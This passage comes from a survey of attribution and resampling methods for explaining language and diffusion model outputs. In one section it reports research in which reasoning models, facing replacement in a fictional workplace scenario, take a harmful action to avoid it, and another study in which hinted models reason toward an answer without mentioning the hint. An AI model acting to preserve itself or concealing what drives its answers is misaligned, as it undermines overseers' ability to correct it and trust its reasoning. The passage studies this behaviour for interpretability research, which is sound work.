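| SQuAD questions, Llama-3-8B | 56.4 | 57.0 | 54.9 | 38.5 |

All three versions of MExGen beat PartitionSHAP in seven of the eight combinations tested, all except the Flan-UL2 row. Leave-one-out did nearly as well as the others, which suggests that much of the gain comes from dividing text into sensible units. The algorithm also matters somewhat, since C-LIME clearly outperformed an off-the-shelf version of LIME with the same units and number of model calls.

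MExGen also did better than asking a model to rank the passages behind its own summary. With DeepSeek-V3 on XSUM, C-LIME scored 12.7 and the model's own ranking scored 10.5. On CNN/Daily Mail the scores were closer, at 14.1 and 13.5. DeepSeek-V3 is now well behind the best models, so the results may be different with a current model.

In a user study, 88 machine-learning practitioners compared explanations of DistilBART summaries. 57% thought the explanation based on BERTScore was truer to how the model wrote the summary, and 35% chose the one based on log-probability. The automated tests had favoured log-probability, which performed best when the scalarizer used for testing differed from the one used for the explanation. The participants couldn't see the model's computation, so their answers are better evidence of which explanations are convincing than of which are correct.

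Every model in these experiments chose the most likely next token at each step, so there was no sampling noise. With sampling, a similarity score could fall below 1 even if the document was unchanged. An analyst would need to average many outputs per altered input to separate the effect of a deletion from chance. The log-probability scalarizer avoids this problem because it scores a fixed text.

### SMILE for image editing and language models

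SMILE is a variant of LIME that compares outputs using statistical distances. The master's thesis *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025) extends it to language models and to image editors that follow written instructions. For an instruction such as "Transform the weather to make it snowing", the software makes versions with some words changed or missing and applies each one to the same starting picture.

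The distance $\Delta_j$ measures how far the $j$-th edited picture is from the edit that the original instruction produced. To calculate it, SMILE converts both pictures to features with DINOv2, an image-recognition network, and takes the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement needed to turn one set of features into the other. A linear model $h_\theta$ then predicts the distance from $z_j$, a list of the words present in the altered instruction:

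$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{J} \sum_{j=1}^{J} w_j \bigl(h_\theta(z_j) - \Delta_j\bigr)^2, \qquad w_j = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\delta_j^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $\delta_j$ is the distance between the altered and original instructions, so small alterations count most. The fitted coefficients are the word scores. The procedure for language models is the same, except that it uses a distance between texts instead of the one between pictures.

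Dehghani found that InstructPix2Pix, an image-editing diffusion model, produced snowy scenes when the altered instruction included "snowing" and snowless ones when it didn't. Comparisons like this help check that an editor responds to the right word. But a distance measures only how much a picture changed, so two words may both get large scores even if omitting one removes the snow and omitting the other changes the buildings.

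SMILE also discards alterations whose effect is not statistically significant. Some of those would have been evidence that a word doesn't matter, so discarding them could exaggerate the remaining effects. Unless the editor uses the same sampling noise for every instruction, part of each distance comes from the random draw.

### HETA and its stability test

Some newer methods use more of a language model's internal structure. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, score the influence of an earlier token $x_i$ on one target token $x_T$ as

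$$\text{Attr}(x_i \to x_T) = M_T[i]\,\bigl(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i\bigr)$$

The factor $M_T[i]$ estimates how much information flows from $x_i$ to the target through the network's attention layers, and the factors for all tokens add up to 1. $S_i$ measures curvature, meaning how quickly the gradient of the target's log-probability changes as the token's embedding changes. $I_i$ is the shift in the next-token probabilities when the software masks the token, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

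$$I_i = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{P^{(i)}(v)}$$

where $P^{(i)}$ is the distribution with $x_i$ masked. Both weights, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, are 0.5 in the experiments. A token with a flow of 0.3, a curvature of 0.2 and a shift of 0.6 gets 0.3 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.12.

HETA includes curvature because a gradient can be close to zero even when a larger change to the input would matter. Pramanik and colleagues give the function $\log(1 + e^z)$ as an example. At $z = -10$, its gradient and second derivative are both about 0.000045, so curvature hardly helps there. The masking term can detect the influence because it measures the effect of a large change. HETA's scores are never negative, so they can't show that a word made the target less likely.

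On a test of long-range word associations with GPT-J, an older open model, HETA scored 10.3 on one faithfulness measure, and the best of nine other methods scored 2.05. A second test placed an irrelevant story before a science passage and subtracted the share of attribution on the story from the share on the evidence. HETA also scored highest on this test, but the published scores are hard to interpret because HETA's go up to 5.10, even though the shares add up to 1 and so can't differ by more than 1.

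Pramanik and colleagues also checked whether sampling settings affect the results. They tried 54 combinations of temperature, top-p, top-k (which keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens) and repetition penalty, with three random seeds each. For Llama-3.1 70B, HETA's three quality scores changed by at most 0.6 to 0.8%, and those of the other methods by at most 2.1 to 3.4%.

This experiment measures the stability of the quality scores, but the attributions for individual texts could change considerably while the average score stayed the same. For a fixed context and target token, sampling settings don't affect the probabilities that HETA uses, because the software applies those settings after the model computes the probabilities. Any change presumably comes from the model generating different text. Comparing attribution rankings across random draws would test the stability of the attributions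 more directly.

### Probabilistic attribution

Deleting a word often leaves a sentence that nobody would write. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, instead average over all the words that could have stood in its place. For a prompt $p$ and response $r$, the score of the token at position $\mu$ is

$$A_\mu = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_v P(r \mid p_{\mu \to v})\, B(v)}$$

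where $p_{\mu \to v}$ is the prompt with token $v$ at that position. $B(v)$ is the probability of $v$ given the rest of the prompt, on both sides. A language model only gives probabilities from left to right, so the method obtains $B(v)$ from Bayes' rule:

$$B(v) \propto P(v \mid p_{<\mu})\; P(p_{>\mu} \mid p_{<\mu}, v)$$

Suppose a prompt contains "payments missed: 1" and the model responds with one word, "declined". Given the rest of the prompt, the model assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the values 0, 1 and 2. With each of these values in the prompt, it would respond "declined" with probability 0.04, 0.2 and 0.5 respectively. The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.134, so the "1" scores log(0.2/0.134) = 0.40. If the prompt had contained a 0 and the model had still responded "declined", the 0 would have scored −1.21, because the other values make that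 response more likely.

A word that can be inferred from the rest of the prompt scores close to zero. If an earlier sentence had already mentioned one missed payment, both $B(1)$ and the ratio would be nearly 1. The score measures what the word adds to its context, which may be much less than what the fact contributes to the decision.

Shilpika and colleagues tested the method on seven prompts and eight small models, with 137 million to 1.7 billion parameters. For each prompt and model, they explained one response, which was the most common of 500 when they used top-p sampling. In one case, Llama-3.2-1B gave a muddled answer to a prompt that used the label "Passage", and part of that word had a negative score. The method indicated that "Sentence" would suit the model better, and replacing "Passage" with it produced a coherent answer.

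They also replaced prompt tokens with likely alternatives and generated new responses. The responses varied more when the replaced token's score was far from zero, whether positive or negative. This is some evidence that the scores identify the words the response is sensitive to. The new method did better than or about as well as five existing methods in most comparisons, but seven prompts are too few to show that it is better in general.

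The method has no settings to tune, but it is slow. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so a 20-token prompt requires around a million evaluations. Shilpika and colleagues suggest restricting the sum to the most likely replacements.

### What the literature uses, and the argument about determinism

*Explainable Generative AI*, published in January 2026, covers 18 earlier reviews and 45 empirical studies. Its table of techniques lists the empirical studies as follows, with five studies in more than one group:

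| Type of technique | Studies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Existing | 19 | LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients |
| Modified or combined | 26 | SHAP with a simpler proxy model; a language model with a knowledge graph |
| New | 6 | Concept Lens, which maps the directions in a GAN's latent space that change an image's meaning |

Many of the studies in the first group didn't explain how models generate text or images. One used LIME and SHAP on a language model fine-tuned to detect online harassment. Another used Grad-CAM, a saliency method, on a classifier that separates real photographs from generated ones. Both are predictive tasks, which the older methods were made for. Of the four studies that involved diffusion models, two were about detecting generated images, one examined features learned from generated pathology images, and one asked users how they thought image generators worked. The tally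 is therefore weak evidence about how well attribution works on generated outputs.

The review searched six databases in April 2025 for peer-reviewed work, excluding preprints. It required phrases such as "explainable AI" and "generative AI" in the title, abstract or keywords. The abstracts for MExGen and HETA contain neither phrase, so even a later search on the same terms would probably have missed both. Much of the research on language models appears first as preprints and uses words like "interpretability" or "attribution", so the review covers only part of the field.

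The review's main theoretical argument is that older methods assume a deterministic model, and that generative models break this assumption, making explanations "unstable, non-reproducible, or only superficially informative". To support the point about instability, it cites *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), which is about attacks on explanations of ordinary classifiers, so instability evidently doesn't require a generative model.

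Randomness in the output doesn't prevent attribution either. A language model's next-token probabilities are a deterministic function of the context. Shilpika and colleagues saw small differences between repeated runs on graphics processors, but these came from rounding, and a stricter software setup can remove them. If the sampling noise is held fixed, a diffusion model's output is also a well-defined function of the prompt, which attribution methods can explain.

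The share of rejections among all possible loan letters is a fixed number for a given prompt, model and settings, so it can be attributed to parts of the prompt, but doing so requires generating many letters. If a prompt has ten sentences and the analyst deletes each in turn, generating 200 letters per version takes 2,200 letters, including those for the original prompt. With a rejection rate near 20%, each difference has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so a sentence that changes the rate by 5 points would be hard to distinguish from one that has no effect.

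### What a surface-level explanation leaves out

The review's description of the results as surface-level is better supported. Even for one finished output, the score for a whole text can hide the part that matters. In a 100-token version of the letter that starts with "Unfortunately", removing the missed payment from the prompt lowers that word's probability from 0.2 to 0.04, which reduces its log-probability by 1.61. Averaged over the letter, that reduction is 0.016.

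Suppose the prompt also asks for a warm tone, and removing that request lowers the log-probability of 40 other tokens by 0.1 each, or 0.04 when averaged over the letter. MExGen would then rank the tone request above the missed payment. That ranking is a reasonable explanation of why the model wrote this particular letter, but a poor explanation of why the applicant was rejected. Scoring only the word that states the decision would rank the missed payment first.

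Even a better score leaves out the steps that led to the output and the other outputs the model could have produced. SMILE, for instance, compares finished pictures, so it cannot identify the denoising step at which the snow appeared.

### Problems that predictive models share

Attribution methods also have several weaknesses unrelated to the generative model's random sampling. LIME, for example, chooses its altered inputs at random, so two runs on the same text can produce different weights, especially when it uses few of them. Reusing the same random seed makes the explanation repeatable but no more accurate.

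Altered inputs may also be unlike anything the model normally receives. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built classifiers that discriminated on real data but behaved harmlessly on the artificial inputs these methods create, so the explanations failed to reveal the discrimination. A milder version of this can occur with a chatbot that wasn't designed to deceive. If deleting words leaves a garbled prompt, the response may reflect the garbling more than the missing information.

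*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on attribution methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is linear if its attributions for the sum of two models equal the sum of its attributions for each model. For flexible models such as neural networks, these attributions can be no better than guessing for some questions about how the output responds to changes near the input.

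For example, suppose two credit models use only the debt ratio, and an applicant has a ratio of 0.8 compared with a baseline of 0.4, the average. In model A, the risk score rises steadily by 0.8 between those values. In model B, it rises by 0.9 up to a ratio of 0.7 and then falls by 0.1. Completeness requires an attribution of 0.8 to the debt ratio in both models, but a slightly lower ratio would reduce the applicant's score in A and raise it in B.

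An applicant can't tell from the 0.8 whether paying off some debt would help, but running the model with the lower debt ratio would show this directly. The theorem implies only that these two properties can't guarantee an answer to this kind of question, so attributions may still be informative in some cases.

Integrated Gradients can also lose completeness in practice, because the guarantee requires the output to change without jumps along the path from baseline to input. If the output stays at 0 for half the path, then jumps to 1 and stays there, the gradient is zero on both sides of the jump. The attributions add up to 0 although the output changed by 1, a residual of 100%.

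Mixture-of-experts models can have such jumps because a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. As the input moves along the path, the router may suddenly switch experts. In an experiment that recomputed the routing along the path, Integrated Gradients left a median residual of 47% to 121%, but its rankings beat random ones on 91% of deletion tests. The order of the features was therefore informative, but the scores did not show what share of the output each feature was responsible for.

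### Financial rules

The difference between a plausible explanation and a tested one matters most where the law requires an explanation. Only three of the 45 studies in the review *Explainable Generative AI* concern finance and business. One of them, a 2024 chapter by Vilone, Sovrano and Lognoul on automated financial advice, makes the legal argument that current generative AI is not explainable enough to meet EU rules. The measurement the review reports for this chapter is readability, but an explanation can be easy to read and still be wrong about what the model computed.

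Two studies by Sachan and colleagues describe another design, which ties a language model's text to decisions from a separate, explainable system and keeps a permanent record of both. A lender could do something similar by having the credit model decide and the language model only write the letter. Shapley values could then explain the decision, and a simple check could confirm that the letter states it correctly. The review lists both studies as unevaluated, so support for the design is only theoretical for now.

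### When attribution is enough

Attribution works best when a generative model performs a predictive task. If a language model labels a message as harassment with a single word, that word's probability is much like a classifier's score. The model generates its answer in one step, and the probabilities of the other labels show how likely the alternatives were.

Attribution is also useful for finding the source of a statement in a summary or an answer based on a document. The analyst should score the words that carry the claim and treat the scores as a ranking, not as percentages. Sentences that repeat the same fact need to be deleted together. If attribution identifies one sentence as the source of a false date, the analyst can correct that sentence and check how the probability of the false date changes. When the model samples its outputs and the probabilities aren't available, the analyst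 needs to run the model repeatedly on both versions of the document.

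## Finding the steps at which generated text settles on an outcome

Feature attribution can show which words in a prompt favoured a rejection letter, but not where in the letter the rejection became almost certain. Analysts can find that point by resampling, which means keeping the first part of a generated text and drawing the rest again many times. The procedure has five steps:

1. Generate one text, called the base text.
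2. Cut it after every token or every sentence.
3. From each cut, have the model write many new continuations, with the same prompt and settings but fresh random numbers.
4. Record the final answer in each continuation.
5. Plot the share of each answer against the position of the cut.

The share of each final result at one cut estimates the probability of that result given the text so far. Together, these probabilities are called the outcome distribution, and a position where the distribution changes sharply is called a forking point.

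Suppose a user asks a model to choose between two suppliers, A and B, and to write out its reasoning first. The analyst draws 100 continuations from each cut:

| Text kept | Continuations choosing A | Continuations choosing B | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 52% | 48% | |
| Sentence 1 | 54% | 46% | 0.02 |
| Sentences 1 to 2 | 55% | 45% | 0.01 |
| Sentences 1 to 3 | 95% | 5% | 0.40 |
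| Sentences 1 to 4 | 96% | 4% | 0.01 |

The last column is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

$$\text{TVD}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

For sentence 3, this is ½ × (|0.95 − 0.55| + |0.05 − 0.45|) = 0.40. The standard error of the difference is about 0.05, so this change is very unlikely to be due to chance. The other changes are well within sampling error.

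Suppose sentence 3 is "Fast delivery matters most here." The 55% chance of choosing A before that sentence is an average over all the continuations the model could have written. If the model makes this point 40% of the time and then chooses A 95% of the time, the other continuations must choose A about 28% of the time, because 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.28 ≈ 0.55. The random draw of sentence 3 therefore largely decided the outcome, which had not been settled before then.

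### Forking Paths

The token-by-token version of this procedure comes from Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. They applied it to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. Their base text always used the most likely next token. At each position they tried every alternative token with a probability of at least 5%, drew 30 continuations from each, and had a second language model extract the final answers. The outcome distribution at position $t$ is then

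$$o_t = \sum_w p(x_t = w \mid x_{<t})\; o_{t,w}$$

where $o_{t,w}$ is the distribution of final answers when token $w$ comes next.

One question required the model to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. For the first 33 tokens, the most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. The 34th token was "Mia", and from then on almost every continuation ended with Mia Sara, who was born on the same day in a different year. If the model had drawn "Robin" at that position, most continuations would have ended with Robin Tunney. The model's answer looked about 100% certain at the end of the text but about 40% certain at the beginning. An analyst who examined only the final probability would have missed the effect of drawing "Mia".

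To separate forks from ordinary fluctuations, the researchers measured how far the outcome distribution had moved from its starting point at each token. They then compared a statistical model with no sudden breaks to one with at least one break, and required odds of nine to one in favour of a break. They analysed 30 questions from each of seven tasks:

| Task | Base texts with at least one fork |
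|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 43% |
| Factual questions that take several steps | 32% |
| Multiple-choice algebra problems | 30% |
| School maths problems | 27% |
| Short stories with a choice of two endings | 7% |
| Keeping track of coin flips | 0% |

With 30 questions per task, chance could easily explain the gap between 43% and 27%, but not the gap between 63% and 0%. Some forks occurred at tokens that seem unimportant. For example, in one maths problem, the most likely answer depended on whether the next token was an opening bracket or the word "by".

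Looking for positions where the model was unsure of the next token is cheaper, because it requires no continuations, but it often picks out the wrong places. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model uncertain between "company" and "company's", where either choice leads to the same result. Drawing continuations shows whether the choice affects the result, but it is expensive. Bigelow and colleagues used about a million tokens per base text, which cost about $2 at the time.

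### How much of the variation is noise

With only 20 or 30 continuations per position, the plotted outcome distribution is jagged, and small forks are hard to tell from chance. In *Forking Fast*, published in August 2026, Bigelow and colleagues collected enough data to tell them apart. They drew 200 continuations per branch for 100 multiple-choice questions, generating 1.77 billion tokens with two 8-billion-parameter models. They resampled Llama-3-8B-Instruct at every token and a DeepSeek reasoning model at every sentence.

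With that many draws, most of the jaggedness disappeared. The curves were flat or drifted slowly, except at a few sharp forks. Across the full dataset, the error fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{S}$ for $S$ draws, as it had for the two questions described earlier. Most of what seemed to be sensitivity to individual words in smaller samples was therefore sampling noise.

If the outcome distribution hardly changes between forks, the analyst can pool draws from neighbouring positions and so needs fewer at each one. Five positions with 20 draws each then provide about as much information as one position with 100. The smoothing method in *Forking Fast* first uses change-point detection to divide the text into segments at likely forks. Within each segment, it averages neighbouring counts, giving nearer positions more weight. It never averages across a detected fork, because that would make a sudden change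 look gradual.

With few draws per branch, smoothing helped about as much as taking three to five times as many samples. For Llama, with cuts every four tokens, the gain was 5.0 times with 5 draws per branch and 3.3 times with 30, but there was no gain with 100. The reasoning model had similar results. With cuts at every token, smoothing pooled more neighbours, and Llama's gain with 5 draws reached 22 times.

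The method was least useful at the largest forks, which the analyst is usually looking for. For changes of at least 0.20, smoothed estimates were slightly worse than raw ones. The 0.40 jump in the supplier example is in this range, so the analyst should check it with extra draws on both sides of the sentence. The method's 90% credible intervals contained the true value only 48 to 64% of the time. Bigelow and colleagues recommend using the estimates without the intervals.

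An AI agent called Silico carried out the research and wrote the first draft under human direction. Statistical theory predicts the square-root result, so that result needs less independent support than the size of the savings does. The savings were measured on short multiple-choice answers and may be different for long reasoning.

### From tokens to sentences

Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied 20 chains of thought from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, on ten maths problems that it solved 25 to 75% of the time. The average response had 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Sampling 100 new continuations from every sentence of one such response would take about 30 million tokens, if each continuation is about as long as the text it replaces. Sampling 100 from every token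 would take nearly 900 million.

Bogdan and colleagues split the text between sentences, partly because a sentence often matches one step in the reasoning. They compared resampling with a test that uses less computation, which stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. Calculations had the largest effect on the answer in that test, but with full resampling, sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered earlier work had the most influence.

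The two tests give different results because a calculation can be necessary without being a decision. Suppose sentence 10 chooses a method and sentence 14 carries it out. A model forced to answer after sentence 10 will often be wrong, so by that test sentence 14 appears to be the important one. But almost every continuation from sentence 10 would have done the same calculation, so resampling identifies the choice of method as the important step.

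Forced answers are still useful for seeing when a model could first state its answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) used them on three open models and found that confidence in the final answer usually jumped at a single sentence. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on maths problems, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The largest jump came 43 to 68% of the way through that model's reasoning, depending on the task, but only 13 to 23% of the way through the reasoning of Google's gemma-4-26B.

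Scalena and colleagues conclude that the text after the jump has almost no influence on the answer, even where the model appears to be checking its work. They tested this by altering 20% of the numbers in the reasoning. When they cut the text at the jump and altered numbers before it, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they kept the whole text and altered only numbers after the jump. This comparison is biased towards their conclusion, because in the second condition the model still had an intact copy of the reasoning that produced the answer. They also kept only texts in which reasoning greatly raised the model's confidence, which makes a large jump more likely. Forcing an answer shows what the model would say if it stopped at that point, but a newly sampled continuation might still lead to a different answer.

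### Thought Branches: what happens without a sentence

In the supplier example, comparing the results before and after sentence 3 understates its effect. The 55% figure includes all the continuations in which the model made the same point about delivery anyway. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, use a measure from *Thought Anchors* that leaves these out:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\bigl[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\bigr]$$

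Here $S_i$ is the original sentence and $T_i$ is the one the model draws in its place. $A_{S_i}$ is the outcome when the original sentence stays, and $A'_{S_i}$ is the outcome after a redraw. The condition $T_i \not\approx S_i$ keeps only redrawn sentences that differ in meaning from the original, as measured by a sentence encoder. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which HETA also uses.

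This measure has a weakness too, because a removed sentence often comes back. The prompt and the earlier text that led the model to mention delivery are still there, so the model may mention it two sentences later. The continuation then counts as one without the sentence, although it contains the same idea. The corrected measure, which Macar and colleagues call counterfactual++ importance, uses only continuations in which no sentence with a similar meaning appears at any later point:

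$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\bigl[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid \forall j \ge i: T_j \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\bigr]$$

Suppose that 20% of the continuations with a different third sentence return to delivery later, and that 95% of those choose A. The three possible comparisons then give quite different results:

| Continuations compared with the original text | Share choosing A | Divergence from 95% |
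|---|---|---|
| All redraws | 55% | 0.69 |
| Redraws with a different third sentence | 28% | 1.57 |
| Redraws that never make the point about delivery | 12% | 2.29 |

Macar and colleagues also measure how hard an idea is to get rid of, which they call its resilience. Their algorithm regenerates the text from the target sentence onwards and finds the new sentence closest to it in meaning. If the two are similar enough, the resilience score rises by one, the new sentence becomes the target, and the process repeats. It stops when no similar sentence appears or when it reaches a set limit. An idea with a score of 1 came back once and then disappeared.

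They used both measures to test whether a model's stated reasons for acting are its actual reasons. In a fictional workplace scenario, the model is about to be replaced and can accept this, object, or take a harmful action to prevent it. For each of four open reasoning models, they took 20 texts that ended in the harmful action and sampled 100 continuations from every sentence. Some of these texts contained statements such as "My primary goal is survival", which seem to explain the action.

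These self-preservation statements had the lowest resilience in all four models, at about 1 to 4 rounds. Removing them had almost no effect on the final choice, with a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. For a choice between two options near fifty-fifty, that would be a shift of 2 to 4 percentage points. Sentences that planned what to do mattered more. Before the correction, all types of sentence had similar scores.

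The correction can also exaggerate importance, because it selects continuations by what happens later in them. A text that never states a plan for the harmful action will rarely end in that action, even if writing the plan down has no effect of its own. This bias may explain part of the high score for planning, but it is unlikely to explain the low score for self-preservation, since it would normally raise that score.

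The self-preservation result calls for caution for other reasons too. Two sets of 100 draws from the same fifty-fifty distribution would have an average divergence of about 0.01 by chance, so values as low as 0.001 may mean that the earlier text had nearly settled the outcome by the time these statements appeared. The experiment also covers only one scenario and only what the models wrote. A tendency to avoid replacement could affect a model's choices without appearing in any sentence, and Macar and colleagues accept that their measures could not detect this.

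### Handwritten edits and the model's own alternatives

Researchers often test a chain of thought by inserting a sentence they wrote, such as an expression of doubt, and checking whether the outcome changes. Macar and colleagues call this an off-policy edit because the model would probably not have written that sentence at that point. To make an on-policy edit, they sample many next sentences from the model and keep those with the intended meaning.

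They compared off-policy and on-policy edits in the workplace scenario and in a related one about disclosing private information. Off-policy edits barely changed how often the models took the harmful action, whether the sentences were written by hand, by another model or by the same model in a different context. On-policy edits had larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated the action. In the workplace scenario, handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the next few words in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.4% for on-policy sentences.

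A sentence the model wrote for a particular point is probably also more specific to that point. For example, a remark that one step of the plan is speculative gives the model more information than a general "I'm not sure". The larger effect may therefore come partly from better content and not only from a more natural fit.

The pattern was different in maths problems, where handwritten sentences had no visible effect in only 9.2% of cases, compared with 32.3% for on-policy sentences. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. Analysts should therefore be careful about treating a null result from a handwritten edit as proof that a step doesn't matter, especially when the model is making a decision rather than doing a calculation.

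Reasoning models are also good at recovering from changes to their reasoning text. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, made seven kinds of edit to the reasoning of nine open models, from paraphrases to false facts and random characters. The models still reached the right answer in most cases, although they had more trouble with early edits. Recovery sometimes more than tripled the length of the reasoning. Every model had solved all the problems before the edits, so recovery may be less reliable on harder problems.

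This recovery does not seem to depend on the models detecting the interference. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) told four large open models that their reasoning might have been altered and asked whether it had (*Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*). Accuracy was usually only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing, even when half of the reasoning was missing.

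### Transplanting reasoning written under a hint

Some influences on an answer never appear in the reasoning. If a prompt says that a professor thinks the answer is B, a model may choose B more often without mentioning the professor. Macar and colleagues used resampling to find where such a hint takes effect.

Researchers gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions, asking each one 100 times with a hint towards a wrong answer and 100 times without it. They found 40 questions on which the hint made the model choose the hinted answer at least 10 percentage points more often. For each of these, they chose one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and cut it after every sentence. At each cut, they pasted the text up to that point into a prompt without the hint and drew 100 continuations. The hint could then influence the continuations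 only through the pasted text.

As the pasted text got longer, the share of hinted answers rose, usually without a jump at any one sentence. The model without the hint did not immediately go back to correct a mistake. Across all the responses, the word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, was 30% less common in those generated with the hint. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly biases many small choices. A search for a single forking point would miss this influence.

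Some rise was inevitable because every chosen chain ended in the hinted answer, so the gradual shape of the rise is more informative. A useful control would be to transplant reasoning that reached the same wrong answer without a hint. If those curves had the same shape, gradual drift would be common to wrong answers in general rather than specific to hints.

### Many texts with one draw each

The same researchers also tried the opposite design, with many base texts and only one new continuation from each cut. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, whether to interview a candidate for an IT job. Each résumé stayed the same except for the name, which suggested a Black or White man or woman. For each of eight résumés and four names, they generated 500 chains of thought. For each résumé, they grouped the sentences from these chains into 32 clusters by meaning and calculated how much the share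 of "yes" decisions changed, on average, after a sentence from each cluster.

A single draw gives almost no information about the effect of one sentence, but the average over a cluster can be fairly precise. If a cluster occurs once in each of the 2,000 texts for a résumé, the standard error is at most about 1.6 percentage points. The strongest effects were clearly larger. For one résumé, the reminder that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the "yes" rate by 7.5 points. For another, noting that the candidate was bilingual lowered it by 5.9 points.

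Many of the other effects were only 1 or 2 points and could be noise. Macar and colleagues report that remarks about a candidate being too senior tended to lead to rejection, but "So maybe he's overqualified" was among the most favourable sentences for four of the eight résumés.

Sentences that led to a "yes" or a "no" also varied in frequency by name. The difference in a cluster's frequency between Black women and White men had a correlation of 0.25 with the cluster's effect on the decision. A separate regression suggested that the sentences accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions between these two groups, although the result was statistically significant for only five résumés. The regression relied on correlations rather than resampling, so it is weaker evidence of causation.

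In the study, for example, the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" comes before a rejection 99% of the time, but its measured effect is tiny because the earlier text has already determined the decision.

### Choosing the settings

The number of draws depends on the size of the change the analyst wants to detect. A response with 144 cuts gives chance 144 opportunities to look like a fork. If the analyst accepts any change larger than two standard errors, about seven false forks are likely. A threshold of three standard errors would usually produce none or one. For two outcomes near fifty-fifty, this threshold requires the following number of draws at each cut:

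| Change in the outcome distribution | Draws per cut |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 28 |
| 0.20 | 113 |
| 0.10 | 450 |
| 0.05 | 1,800 |

Cutting the text at every token can locate a fork at a single bracket, but it usually takes too much compute for long reasoning. Cutting between sentences is a sensible default, and the analyst can then examine the tokens inside any sentence where the outcome changes.

Spacing the cuts more widely saves money but can miss a fork. In *Forking Fast*, with 30 draws per branch, the average error near forks was 0.067 with cuts every 4 tokens, 0.094 with every 8 and 0.159 with every 16. The error hardly rose with wider spacing than that, because the analysis had already missed the fork. A reasonable compromise is to start with widely spaced cuts and add more wherever two neighbouring results differ, though this can still miss two forks that cancel each other out between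 cuts.

A limit on the length of continuations can create false forks. When the text is cut later, the model has less work left, so more continuations finish within the limit, and the success rate may jump even though nothing important happened in the text. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) tested for this by comparing continuations with fresh attempts that had the same total number of tokens. Across 89 maths problems and two small models, the model's earlier text gave a large advantage that a fresh attempt could not match in only one of the 178 combinations.

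Bulut also shows that very small samples can mislead. With four draws per cut, a model whose true success rate is 50% has a 31% chance of succeeding at least three times. These results concern success at solving a problem, so they don't rule out forks between different answers, because a text can switch from one wrong answer to another without any change in its success rate.

An analyst must define the outcome of open-ended text before looking for forks in it. In the story task, Bigelow and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to finish with one of two given endings, which made the results easy to count. Because the outcome was the ending, the 7% figure provides little evidence about forks in characters, setting or style. An analyst could use a classifier to measure one of these properties, but the forks for another property might be in different places.

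Limited access to models can be an obstacle, as well as cost. Resampling a chain of thought requires the model to continue from partial reasoning that the analyst supplies. According to Napa and colleagues, the interfaces of the leading proprietary models did not allow this as of May 2026. Most of the evidence on reasoning therefore comes from open models, many of them small.

### From influential text to internal computation

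Resampling shows which text affects an outcome, but not which computations inside the network produce that effect. If sentence 3 raises the probability of choosing a particular supplier from 55% to 95%, the result doesn't show which parts of the network responded to the word "delivery", or whether the network had already represented a preference for that supplier before generating the sentence.

Resampling also measures a sentence's total effect, including everything it causes the model to write afterwards. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) gives this as a reason to use a more local method, which estimates how each step affects the later steps already in the text. Bogdan and colleagues tried to isolate direct effects by blocking the network's attention to one sentence and measuring the change in its predictions for later ones. The resulting scores had an average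 correlation of only 0.20 with those from resampling. Some disagreement is expected because the two methods measure different effects, but noise probably contributes too.

Other researchers have looked for signs of forks in the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token. Scalena and colleagues trained small classifiers on these activations to detect whether a model had reached its final answer. Stopping the reasoning when a classifier detected this reduced the number of tokens used on maths problems by a median of 35 to 55%, depending on the model, with little loss of accuracy.

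Zur, Bigelow and colleagues, in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (2025), combined resampling with steering, which alters the model's activations to push it towards a particular answer. In one maths problem, the success of steering changed at the same tokens as the outcome distribution. This suggests that the network's internal state can become easier or harder to redirect where the text forks, but it doesn't identify the features responsible for the change.

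## Finding when a diffusion model settles on content

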